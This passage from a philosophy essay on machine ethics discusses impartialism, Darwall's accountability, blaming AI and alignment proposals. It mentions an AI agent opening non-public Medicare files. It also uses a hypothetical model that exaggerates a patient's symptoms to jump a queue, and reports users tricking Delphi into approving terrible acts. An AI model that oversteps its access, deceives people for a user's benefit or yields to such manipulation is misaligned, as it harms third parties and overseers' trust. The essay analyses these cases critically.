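2. We discover that they are sometimes misinformed or have something to gain. A child whose mother praises him for a picture that his brother drew may enjoy it at first, but not for long. Later he may discount her praise even for his own pictures, because she is his mother.
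3. We come to want to deserve approval, and not only to get it. So we imagine a well-informed spectator with no stake in the matter and ask what he would think of us.
4. This spectator may still share the prejudices of our society. We correct these by learning more about the people it looks down on and by imagining what it is like to be them.

Ben-Moshe illustrates the last step with John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans and slept safely in their towns, in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door. He used what he had seen there to contradict people who defended the slave trade by calling Africans savages.

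Smith's spectator can move most of us because we want to deserve approval, but he can't move anyone who lacks this desire. Ben-Moshe doubts that many adults lack it completely, though he admits that he hasn't proved this. If some do, the spectator can no more move them than the point of view of the universe could move Sidgwick's egoist. The stranger might also prefer you to think about her pain rather than about whether you deserve praise.

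It would be hard to build a machine like Smith's spectator, who feels with the people he judges. But if Kawall is right that we can predict reactions we don't share, a machine might be able to predict the spectator's.

### An adviser that starts from your values

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu adapted Firth's idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017). They proposed software that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but would start from its user's own principles and values. Someone who cares about animals and doesn't have much money might ask it which eggs to buy. It could consider far more facts about farms and prices than she has time to look up, and the picture on the box wouldn't affect its advice. Giubilini and Savulescu think such an adviser would respect her autonomy because the values are hers.

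She can learn from advice like this about reasons she already has. Williams's drinker has a reason to put down his glass of petrol before anyone tells him what is in it. Williams should have no objection to such advice, because the adviser works out what follows from her motives and the facts, which is close to what Williams meant by sound deliberation.

But this also weakens it as an impartial judge. If a man cares nothing for strangers, advice that starts from his values will let him keep the painkiller. An adviser modelled more closely on Firth's observer would tell him to hand it over, but he might ignore it. So advice that follows the user's values more closely is more likely to move him but less likely to come from the impartial standpoint. The adviser could still help the many people who care about strangers but forget about them or make excuses.

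If instead the adviser has an excellent record but you can't follow its reasoning, its advice is evidence that you have a reason to act. But the adviser has no more authority over you than Darwall's neighbour who is good with money. If you ignore its advice and keep the painkiller, you may wrong the stranger but not the program. Even if you accept the advice, you have to realise, like Perry's shopper, that you are the one who has to act.

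### Adam and his father

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks something is wrong with asking a machine at all. In his example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who often put his family first in practice, and he left no instructions. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice, and sleeps well that night.

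Sparrow never tells us the app's answer, and Adam's behaviour seems shallow whatever it was. But nobody would criticise a man for using an app to calculate his mortgage interest, or for letting a good mechanic decide how to mend his car. Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference with two claims.

Moral problems belong to particular people. Anyone competent could do the mortgage calculation in your place, and if the app gets it wrong, you can tell yourself that you acted sensibly. But nobody else can make Adam's decision for him. If he later feels remorse, it will be about what he did to his father, not about the app's reasoning.

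Sparrow also claims that the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father may have something to say to Adam. The same sentence can be profound when she says it and banal on a tea towel. Her life shows that she understands what is at stake, and we can see in her face and hear in her voice whether she means it. Because a machine has no such life or face, Sparrow thinks we could never distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and that at most it could advise us as a book does.

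The example supports the claim about decisions better than the claim about advice. Adam would be just as shallow if he did whatever the wise woman told him and then slept soundly. It seems wrong that he stops thinking, but he could use the app and keep thinking. He could ask it what he has overlooked, or ask for the strongest case for the choice he doesn't want to make. Sparrow accepts that anyone can usefully explain an ethical theory to us or supply the facts, such as how well Zack is likely to recover.

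Sparrow also accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that we can't make a decision right by approving of it. So the sentence on the tea towel may be true. The wise woman may help Adam see that three strangers' lives matter, or that his father is not a supply of organs. But both things were true before she spoke, and would be true if he had learned them from a machine. An impartialist needs to show only that Adam has a reason to act, and the woman's authority explains why he listens to her rather than why he has that reason.

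Sparrow also thinks that machines acting on their own can't act ethically, because no decision could be a decision *for them* in the way that Adam's is for him, and they couldn't feel remorse. The Andersons reply to such worries that a machine can do the right thing and cite a good principle for it without being morally responsible. They want its designers to take the blame for its mistakes, though whether this is enough depends on whom the machine's victims can hold to account.

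### A watch in an open case

Hooker and Kim want to derive ethical rules for machines from the structure of an agent's own reasons, without relying on ethicists' intuitions or a ranking of outcomes. When someone acts for reasons, she follows a plan of the form "If these reasons apply, do this". Hooker and Kim require each plan to pass three tests before a programmer may build it into a machine. They treat the programmer as the one who acts, so the machine needn't be an agent.

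Their *generalization* test is whether you could still have your reasons for acting if everyone with those reasons acted as you do. They apply it to a shopper, *a*, who sees watches in an open case with no guard or camera nearby.

1. Her plan is "If I would like a new watch (*C*₁) and can get away with stealing one (*C*₂), I will steal one (*A*)."
2. She takes these reasons to be enough to justify the theft. Whether reasons justify an act can't depend on who has them, so she must take them to justify it for anyone.
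3. Hooker and Kim conclude that in choosing this plan for herself, she chooses it for everyone. The plan passes only if she can rationally believe that the following is possible:

 *C*₁(*a*) ∧ *C*₂(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x* (*C*₁(*x*) ∧ *C*₂(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*))

In words, she has both reasons and steals a watch, and so does everyone else who has both reasons. Many customers would like a watch and could get away with stealing one. If they all stole one, the shop would lock the case and install cameras. She could then no longer get away with it, so *C*₂ would be false. She can't rationally believe that the whole formula could be true, so the plan fails.

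People could cheat the test by describing their plans very narrowly. For example, an ambulance driver might turn on his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss and traffic is heavy. This happens so rarely that every driver could do it without any noticeable effect on the city. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, his real reason is that he needs to be on time. The test then applies to the more general plan of using the siren whenever he needs to be on time, and that plan fails.

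The *autonomy* test forbids plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans. If your plan is to cross the road when no cars are coming, I mustn't pull you back from an empty road. But I may pull you out of the way of a car you haven't seen, because you didn't plan to cross in front of it. The *utilitarian* test then requires you to choose, from the plans that pass the other two tests, one that you can rationally believe does the most good.

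Applying the tests, Hooker and Kim reach a different conclusion from the Andersons about the patient who refuses her medicine. They say that notifying the overseer doesn't violate her autonomy, because she merely prefers that the overseer not know, and a preference isn't a plan of action. But if she would lose privileges she plans to use as a result, the machine may notify the overseer only if she gave informed consent to this policy beforehand.

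The objection about the two goalkeepers applies to the third step of the argument about the watch. A thief can accept that her reasons would justify anyone in stealing a watch and still hope that nobody else steals one. She contradicts herself only if choosing a plan means choosing that everyone should follow it, which is a much stronger claim than that everyone would be justified in following it.

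John Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, accepts the stronger claim. He thinks unethical behaviour rests on incoherent reasons, which can't explain what someone does, so it isn't really action. He concludes that a machine that always acted for reasons would always be ethical. But a thief who watches a shop for a week before stealing from it surely acts, and denying that her theft is an action gives her no reason to stop.

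The generalization test also doesn't seem to explain why the theft is wrong. The shopkeeper's complaint is that the watch was hers. She would have the same complaint even if she were so rich or careless that she never locked the case, but the plan might then pass the test. Hooker and Kim could reply that the theft fails the autonomy test instead, because the shopkeeper was planning to sell the watch. That explanation is better, and it depends on what one person does to another.

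Della Foresta objects that an earlier Kantian machine, proposed by Thomas Powers, had no way to decide between conflicting rules. This objection applies less to Hooker and Kim's machine, because its utilitarian test chooses between the plans that pass the first two tests. But if every available plan fails one of those two tests, the machine still cannot choose. An impartialist may also point out that the machine still needs her ranking of outcomes to choose between the plans the first two tests permit.

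### What a model's answers can show

Researchers have also tried to teach machines ethics from ordinary people's judgments. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put online Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of such judgments. Delphi correctly classified killing a bear to please your child as wrong and killing one to save your child as acceptable. Users soon found that they could get it to rate terrible acts as acceptable by adding that these would make everybody happy. Critics also objected that Delphi could at best predict what people *call* wrong. Sparrow makes the same complaint about machine ethics that relies on majority opinion, since majorities once accepted slavery.

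Later researchers put moral questions to general-purpose language models. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2024), Marraffini and colleagues gave 15 models statements based on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Most of the models gave answers that strongly favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. Their answers apparently imply that a person should give up a leg for a stranger but should not harm one person to save several.

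*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o, with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. When good results conflicted with a moral rule, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model might therefore advise against doing something and, when the question was reversed, against not doing it.

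This last result makes it hard to say that the models take any standpoint. Firth's observer always judges consistently, and someone who wants to know whether to keep the painkiller shouldn't get a different answer because she asked whether to give it away. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may be more consistent.

Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show which principles a system acts on. A model loses nothing when it writes that you should give up your leg, whereas the people who gave a kidney to a stranger did lose one. Suppose a model writes that everyone's health matters equally, and its user then has it book a hospital appointment. It might exaggerate her symptoms to get her the last place that week, at the expense of someone more seriously ill. We would have to look at the bookings to find out whether it acts impartially.

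A machine can also evaluate outcomes without using the evaluation to benefit anyone. A robot that can predict what will hurt a person can use that prediction to protect or harm them. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield reports that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code.

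## Machines that answer to people and can be held to account

A model that exaggerates its user's symptoms to get her a hospital appointment may leave a sicker man waiting. An impartialist can explain what went wrong by comparing how badly the two patients needed the appointment. Darwall would add that the man has a complaint, because he could demand that nobody take his place by lying. But it's unclear whether he can complain to the model or only to the people who built and use it.

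### What a machine would need

On Darwall's account, obligations depend on what other people have the authority to demand, and nobody can be accountable who can't hold himself accountable. So a machine that owed the man anything would have to be able to do three things:

1. *Recognise the demand as authoritative.* When the man says "Stop lying about her symptoms", the machine must take him to have the right to demand this. It isn't enough for it to register that he is displeased.
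2. *Act on the demand for that reason.* If the machine stops only because its developer trained it to keep complaints low, it fails.
3. *Hold itself to the demand.* The machine must be able to judge that it acted wrongly, and this judgement must lead it to correct the booking even if nobody else has noticed.

An obedient machine might not meet the first requirement. If a healthy stranger orders it to give *him* the appointment and it obeys, it has treated his order just as it would treat the sick man's complaint. Someone who recognises authority can also tell when it is missing, as the White Army private can when a Red Army sergeant gives him orders.

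The second requirement is hard to test. Darwall's naive practical reasoner would correct the booking too, because the outcome is better if the sicker patient goes first. We could try a case where the better outcome conflicts with a person's claim. Suppose the man refuses to let the machine send his records to another clinic, although sending them would do him a little good. A machine that considered only outcomes would send them. If the machine doesn't, we still don't know why. It may recognise his authority over his own records, or it may follow a rule about records, as Darwall's scrupulous man keeps off people's feet, without thinking that it answers to anybody.

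### Companies as a test case

We already hold some things accountable that aren't human beings. In April 2017 a doctor named David Dao suffered serious injuries when officers forcibly removed him from a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame him, which made people angrier, and much of their anger was with United itself. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, use Darwall's account to work out what a company would have to be like for such anger to make sense. They set three conditions:

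- **Attitude.** Outsiders must be able to form reactive attitudes, such as resentment, towards the company.
- **Address.** By expressing these attitudes to the company, they must be able to start a dialogue with it. You can be furious with a hurricane, but you can't start a dialogue with one.
- **Authority.** The company must be able to acknowledge other people's moral authority. It has to treat them as sources of reasons, look at its own conduct from their point of view, and then either justify itself or make amends.

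They don't claim that any company meets all three, but they describe in practical terms what meeting them would take. You can speak to a person directly, but you can address a company only through a forum, such as a contact form, a newspaper or a court. Everyone must have access to at least one forum, if only through a representative. The company also needs a procedure for passing what people say there to its decision-makers. If it hires someone to read its Twitter mentions but gives him nobody to report to, people on Twitter still can't address the company.

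The hospital model does badly on this test. Its user can talk to it, but the sicker man can't, and he probably doesn't know it exists. The user's own complaints may also have no effect, because a chatbot can apologise and then make the same mistake with the next patient if the system doesn't carry complaints between conversations. A developer could fix both problems without settling any question about the machine's mind.

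The third condition is harder. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, that runs good schools in developing countries and learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, decides that nobody is likely to find out, and covers up the abuse to protect its mission. ImpactCo can reason, revise its goals and stick to its decisions. But its culture lets it consider the victims only as a threat to its work, so it can't acknowledge their authority. ImpactCo also reasoned badly, as an impartialist will object, since cover-ups usually do great harm. But a machine that calculated the harm perfectly would still treat the children's complaint only as evidence about welfare.

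Some philosophers think companies fail the first condition because they can't feel anything. David Shoemaker argues that an angry victim wants the wrongdoer to feel remorse, and that she could never be sure an apology was sincere if the wrongdoer couldn't feel that pain. Morrison and colleagues reply that we can't be sure people are sincere either. They say we look for credible signs, and a company gives one when it makes amends and binds itself to new procedures. They also argue that acknowledging others' claims doesn't depend on having the usual feelings. On their account, autistic people who lack some of the usual emotional responses can still acknowledge what others may demand of them, while psychopaths can't.

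If this is right, a developer wouldn't make a machine accountable by giving it artificial guilt or resentment. A model that writes movingly about its shame meets none of the three requirements unless the man's claim also changes what it does. A model could also be accountable without feeling real guilt.

But the best reason to think that United can see itself from a passenger's point of view is that its employees can, and that it has ways of combining their judgements. A machine has no employees, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

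Morrison and colleagues conclude that moral agency is partly a matter of policy, since a company can open or close the channels through which people reach it. An awkward consequence is that a company that shut its complaints office and ignored the press might stop being a moral agent, and so escape blame for what it did next. We would surely still blame the managers who shut the office. Similarly, if a developer builds a machine that can't receive complaints, people can take their complaints to the developer instead.

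### Whether blaming a machine has a point

Strawson contrasted the reactive attitudes with the *objective attitude*, which we take towards someone whom we manage or train instead of blaming. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that this is the right attitude to take towards AI. He distinguishes excuses from exemptions. If turbulence makes the passenger beside you spill coffee over you, he has an excuse, but you could still blame him if he did it on purpose next time. A small child is exempt because of the kind of agent she is. Tollon thinks AI systems are exempt as well, in each of three senses of responsibility that he takes from Shoemaker:

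- *Attributability* concerns character. We admire or despise people for what they care about, and AI systems don't care about anything.
- *Answerability* concerns judgement. We ask people to justify their decisions, but an AI system can give us at most a technical explanation of how it reached an output.
- *Accountability* concerns regard for others. We are angry with people who ignore our interests, and AI systems can't weigh interests or take up the point of view of the person they harmed.

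Tollon was writing about the systems of the time. When asked, a newer language model will write a justification for almost any decision and mention everybody's interests. That justification may have little to do with what produced the decision, so this doesn't refute him, but it's no longer enough to say that such systems offer only technical explanations. Tollon also worried that companies might use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in how they design their systems.

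Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask a different question. They leave open whether an AI system can be blameworthy, and ask whether blaming one could still do what blame is good for. Their main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety. They go through the functions of blame one at a time:

| What blame does | Does it work on the car? |
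|---|---|
| Gives the guilty what they deserve | No. The car can't suffer, and they doubt that such suffering is good anyway |
| Changes behaviour | Yes, if engineers build cars that learn from blame |
| Starts a conversation about what was wrong | Yes, at least among ourselves |
| Protests against bad treatment | Yes. Pedestrians can stand up for their safety |
| Signals what we value | Yes. Bystanders and victims can see which norms we hold |
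| Adjusts a relationship | Yes. We can stop relying on the car |

They conclude that we have a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They also answer the objection that it is unfair to blame something that isn't blameworthy. They argue that such blame is unfair to people because it hurts them, whereas it doesn't hurt a car.

Darwall would raise Strawson's Point, because blaming an innocent man could bring all these benefits too. Altehenger and Menges can reply that they never said the car was to blame. This reply is consistent, but it weakens their account of protest. They compare blaming the car with condemning long-dead slaveholders, who cannot hear us. We can condemn the slaveholders because they were answerable to the people they enslaved. If the car was never answerable to the pedestrians, their protest makes more sense when directed at whoever gave it those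 priorities.

They accept that blaming a machine could let its designer or manufacturer off too lightly, but answer that sometimes nobody else is blameworthy, and that sometimes the culprit is absent and the victim needs support at once. If a robot waiter served white customers first, you might well want to speak up for a customer it ignored. But you could tell her, and the whole restaurant, that this is outrageous without addressing the robot. Most of what they value in blame seems available to people who condemn what a machine did and then look for someone to answer for it.

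### Can a language model commit itself?

A language model gives a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next, and a sampling procedure picks one, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this variation isn't choice. He thinks only an agent that undertakes commitments can be responsible, and that to undertake them, its thoughts must mean something *to it* and it must be able to take its actions as its own.

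A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because we interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's words have only this borrowed meaning. The model may write that you ought to keep your promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding.

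Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make an act someone's own. His other arguments are weaker. People contradict themselves about promises too, and we hold them responsible because they can see the contradiction when we point it out and then stick to one view. We can partly test whether a model can do this. Keshet also infers a great deal from how models work, but a description of brain cells leaves out reasons just as a description of probabilities does. And he writes that developers don't use sampling during training, although they commonly do in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and the training strengthens those that score well. This doesn't give a model commitments, but it means that learning to predict human text is only part of its training.

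Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that a machine could match our inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so this reply doesn't fully answer them.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a functionalist view of moral agency. Semler imagines TJ, an English-speaking extraterrestrial who lands on Earth and whose insides we don't yet understand. We would need criteria for deciding whether TJ was a moral agent, and Semler argues that conscious experience isn't one of them. So a machine could in principle be a moral agent. But Semler thinks existing systems don't qualify, because they lack mental states and so can't act intentionally, and because they have very little of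 the moral competence an agent needs. Semler and Keshet therefore agree that present machines aren't moral agents, but disagree about what would have to change for a machine to become one.

Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. Darwall would probably resist this distinction, because he explains an act's wrongness by the blame people would deserve for doing it without an excuse.

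In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where other people can challenge you, sanction you and stop treating you as entitled to what you say, so a machine's internal workings don't settle whether it can undertake one. When people talk to language models, only the people do any of this. They decide whether an answer is correct, and they bear the responsibility if they rely on it. Fenoglio thinks the same would be true of a more capable model, and even of models that can report some of their own internal states, which experiments suggest they can do unreliably. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine a position in such a practice.

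This is the closest of the three to a second-personal view, but it has trouble explaining the standing of slaves. If standing were only a position in an existing practice, slaves would have had none, because a slave society gives them no position from which to challenge anyone. Darwall can say that they had standing all along because they were able to make and answer demands. By the same reasoning, a machine with that ability would be accountable before any institution recognised it, and it could also make demands of us. Declaring a machine a legal person wouldn't give it that ability.

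### Rescue by a robot

Ho argues in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* that what justifies a person in doing something does not always justify a machine that is accountable to nobody, even if the machine behaves better than most people. Ho uses cases of paternalism, where someone interferes with you against your will for your own good. The argument covers only robots without emotions or consciousness.

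Jane falls on the stairs, and a stranger called Charlie comes to help her. She waves him away, but he gives her a hand anyway and says he is glad to help. Ho, following Strawson, thinks people are by default in a relationship in which they expect goodwill from one another. This gives Charlie a reason to help in addition to the reasons that would apply to anyone, and Ho calls it a *human-relative reason*. A robot isn't part of the relationship, so it doesn't have this reason. Because the reason favours interfering, paternalism by a robot is harder to justify than paternalism by a person, other things being equal. Often they aren't equal, for example because the robot is stronger or the rescue is dangerous.

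Ho also discusses a scene from the film *I, Robot*. After a car accident, a detective named Spooner and a young girl are drowning, and a passing robot can save only one. Spooner tells it to save the girl, but it saves him because he has a 45% chance of survival and she has 11%. The experience makes him distrust robots. If a human rescuer had ignored his plea, Spooner could have resented her. She could have told him that she meant no disrespect, and he might have forgiven her. Ho thinks none of this makes sense with the robot, and that this makes its interference less acceptable to Spooner.

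Godwin would have approved of the robot's choice. An impartialist can say that the odds justify the choice whoever makes it, and that Spooner's lasting distress is one more effect to count. Goodwill also probably doesn't strengthen the case for overriding someone. The parents who nag their adult daughter about broccoli mean well, but Darwall thinks they still fail to respect her. If people owe one another respect as well as help, the relationship between Charlie and Jane also gives Charlie a reason to leave Jane alone. Ho allows that human-relative reasons can be outweighed by other reasons and must fit the circumstances, but doesn't show that the relationship favours interference overall.

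It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that anyone who overrides your wishes for your own good should be able to answer to you afterwards, which the robots in Ho's examples can't do. Ho accepts that people who deploy robots act through them, so Spooner could resent those people. That is a good reason for someone to take responsibility in advance for what a rescue robot may do against people's will.

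Ho thinks robots also have less standing to blame us. If a couple argue loudly in a shopping mall, other shoppers may complain because the couple are disrespecting them. A robot on an errand for its owner isn't a person, so the couple aren't disrespecting it and its complaint would be meddling. It could presumably still pass on a shopper's complaint.

### Whether people owe anything to machines

A being that can't answer for itself, such as a baby, can still have claims on us. Most philosophers who ask whether machines have moral status look for some property, such as the ability to suffer. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh look instead at how people relate to machines. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, develop this approach because they think nobody can verify whether a machine is conscious. They ask what obligations arise from people's relationships with AI systems,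 whether or not the systems have experiences.

One of Pasandi and Pasandi's cases is Replika, an app that gives people an artificial companion. When the company changed the companions' personalities without asking users, some users' mental health got measurably worse. Pasandi and Pasandi want developers to assess such effects on relationships, much as they already assess other risks.

The advice is sensible, and regulators can follow it without a theory of consciousness. But the harm in this case was to the users. An impartialist would count it like any other harm, and it doesn't show that anyone owed the companions anything. If people's attachment could give a machine moral status, a popular doll might have it, while a suffering machine that nobody liked would not. Darwall and Wallace don't think your claims on other people depend on whether anyone is fond of you. Scanlon's conditions for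 having a trustee, which include that there is something it is like to be that being, seem a better guide for machines as well. Applying them means asking whether a machine is conscious, which Pasandi and Pasandi hoped to avoid.

### Claims, roles and simulated agreement

A machine that can't owe anyone anything can still act on terms that people would accept as fair. Several researchers have proposed this as a goal for *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to act on suitable goals and values. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They want machines to follow principles from a fair process, because people who disagree about values still need a justification they can all accept.

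*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues against building machines to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's added together. It proposes that a machine should meet the norms of its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Sydney Levine and colleagues, 2025) proposes that machines should estimate what the affected people would agree to. Because working this out in full takes a lot of effort, a machine would often use rules of thumb that approximate the agreement.

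Suppose the hospital's form has no box for the user's worst symptom, and the model could get her seen in time by exaggerating another. A machine that maximises total welfare will exaggerate whenever it expects this to do more good than harm. A machine that follows the norms of a good receptionist will argue her case as hard as it can, but won't lie on the form. A machine that simulates an agreement might conclude that patients would reject a rule allowing such lies, because everybody's machine would then exaggerate and the forms would be useless. A sophisticated welfare maximiser might also decide not to lie for this reason, but only if it expected its own lie to help make the forms useless.

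Each relational proposal has a weakness. Some roles are unjust, so a machine that plays its role well may treat people badly unless those people had a real say in the role. If cars sacrifice the passenger in car B under a simulated agreement, he could object that he never saw its terms or agreed to them. Levine and colleagues could answer, as Scanlon might, that they are testing whether a decision is justifiable, not claiming that anyone consented. But then the machine must know which objections are reasonable. If it decides this by imagining people who don't know who they will be, Harsanyi would argue that they would choose to maximise average welfare. Animals and future people can't take part in negotiations, whereas a welfare maximiser counts them from the start.

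One argument for the relational proposals is that a machine's estimate of everyone's welfare may be badly wrong. If the machine acts only on that estimate, a patient's protest can stop it only by changing the estimate. A machine that must respect the patient's refusal will stop even if its estimate is still wrong.

All of these proposals are about what a machine should do, and Darwall's naive practical reasoner could be built to do any of it without having the idea of owing anything to anyone. The proposals do, however, give people a standard for holding the developer to account.

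### Who answers for the machine

Two developers have published long descriptions of how their models should behave, and neither describes an impartial maximiser. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on the model, then those of users. Under these versions, the model should consider the benefit to humanity when interpreting these rules, but it shouldn't pursue that benefit as a goal unless told to.

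Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also generally gives more weight to the businesses that deploy the model than to users. A business may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. For example, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

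These look most like norms for a role. The protections for users also resemble claims, since the business that pays for the model can't waive them. But a user who doesn't get these protections has to take this up with a company. The sicker man in the hospital example isn't a user, since he gives the model no instructions, but under both documents the model should avoid harming people like him. An impartialist will object that his health matters as much as the user's, and Wallace will object that the man has a claim of his own.

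In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Parliament questioned OpenAI, which answered for the agent. In Morrison and colleagues' terms, parliament was a state forum, and the company had people with the authority to speak for it. An agent's own account of why it opened a file might be useful in an inquiry, as a flight recorder is after a crash. But a company, unlike an agent, can pay compensation and undertake to train the next version differently.

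An impartialist can support this arrangement because developers will take more care if they know they must answer for their machines. Darwall can support it because people are entitled to an answer from whoever sent the agent out. They would disagree about whether to blame a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. If making the developer pay would lead to safer machines, the impartialist has a reason to blame it as well. Darwall could accept a law that made the developer pay, but he would deny that the developer was to blame.
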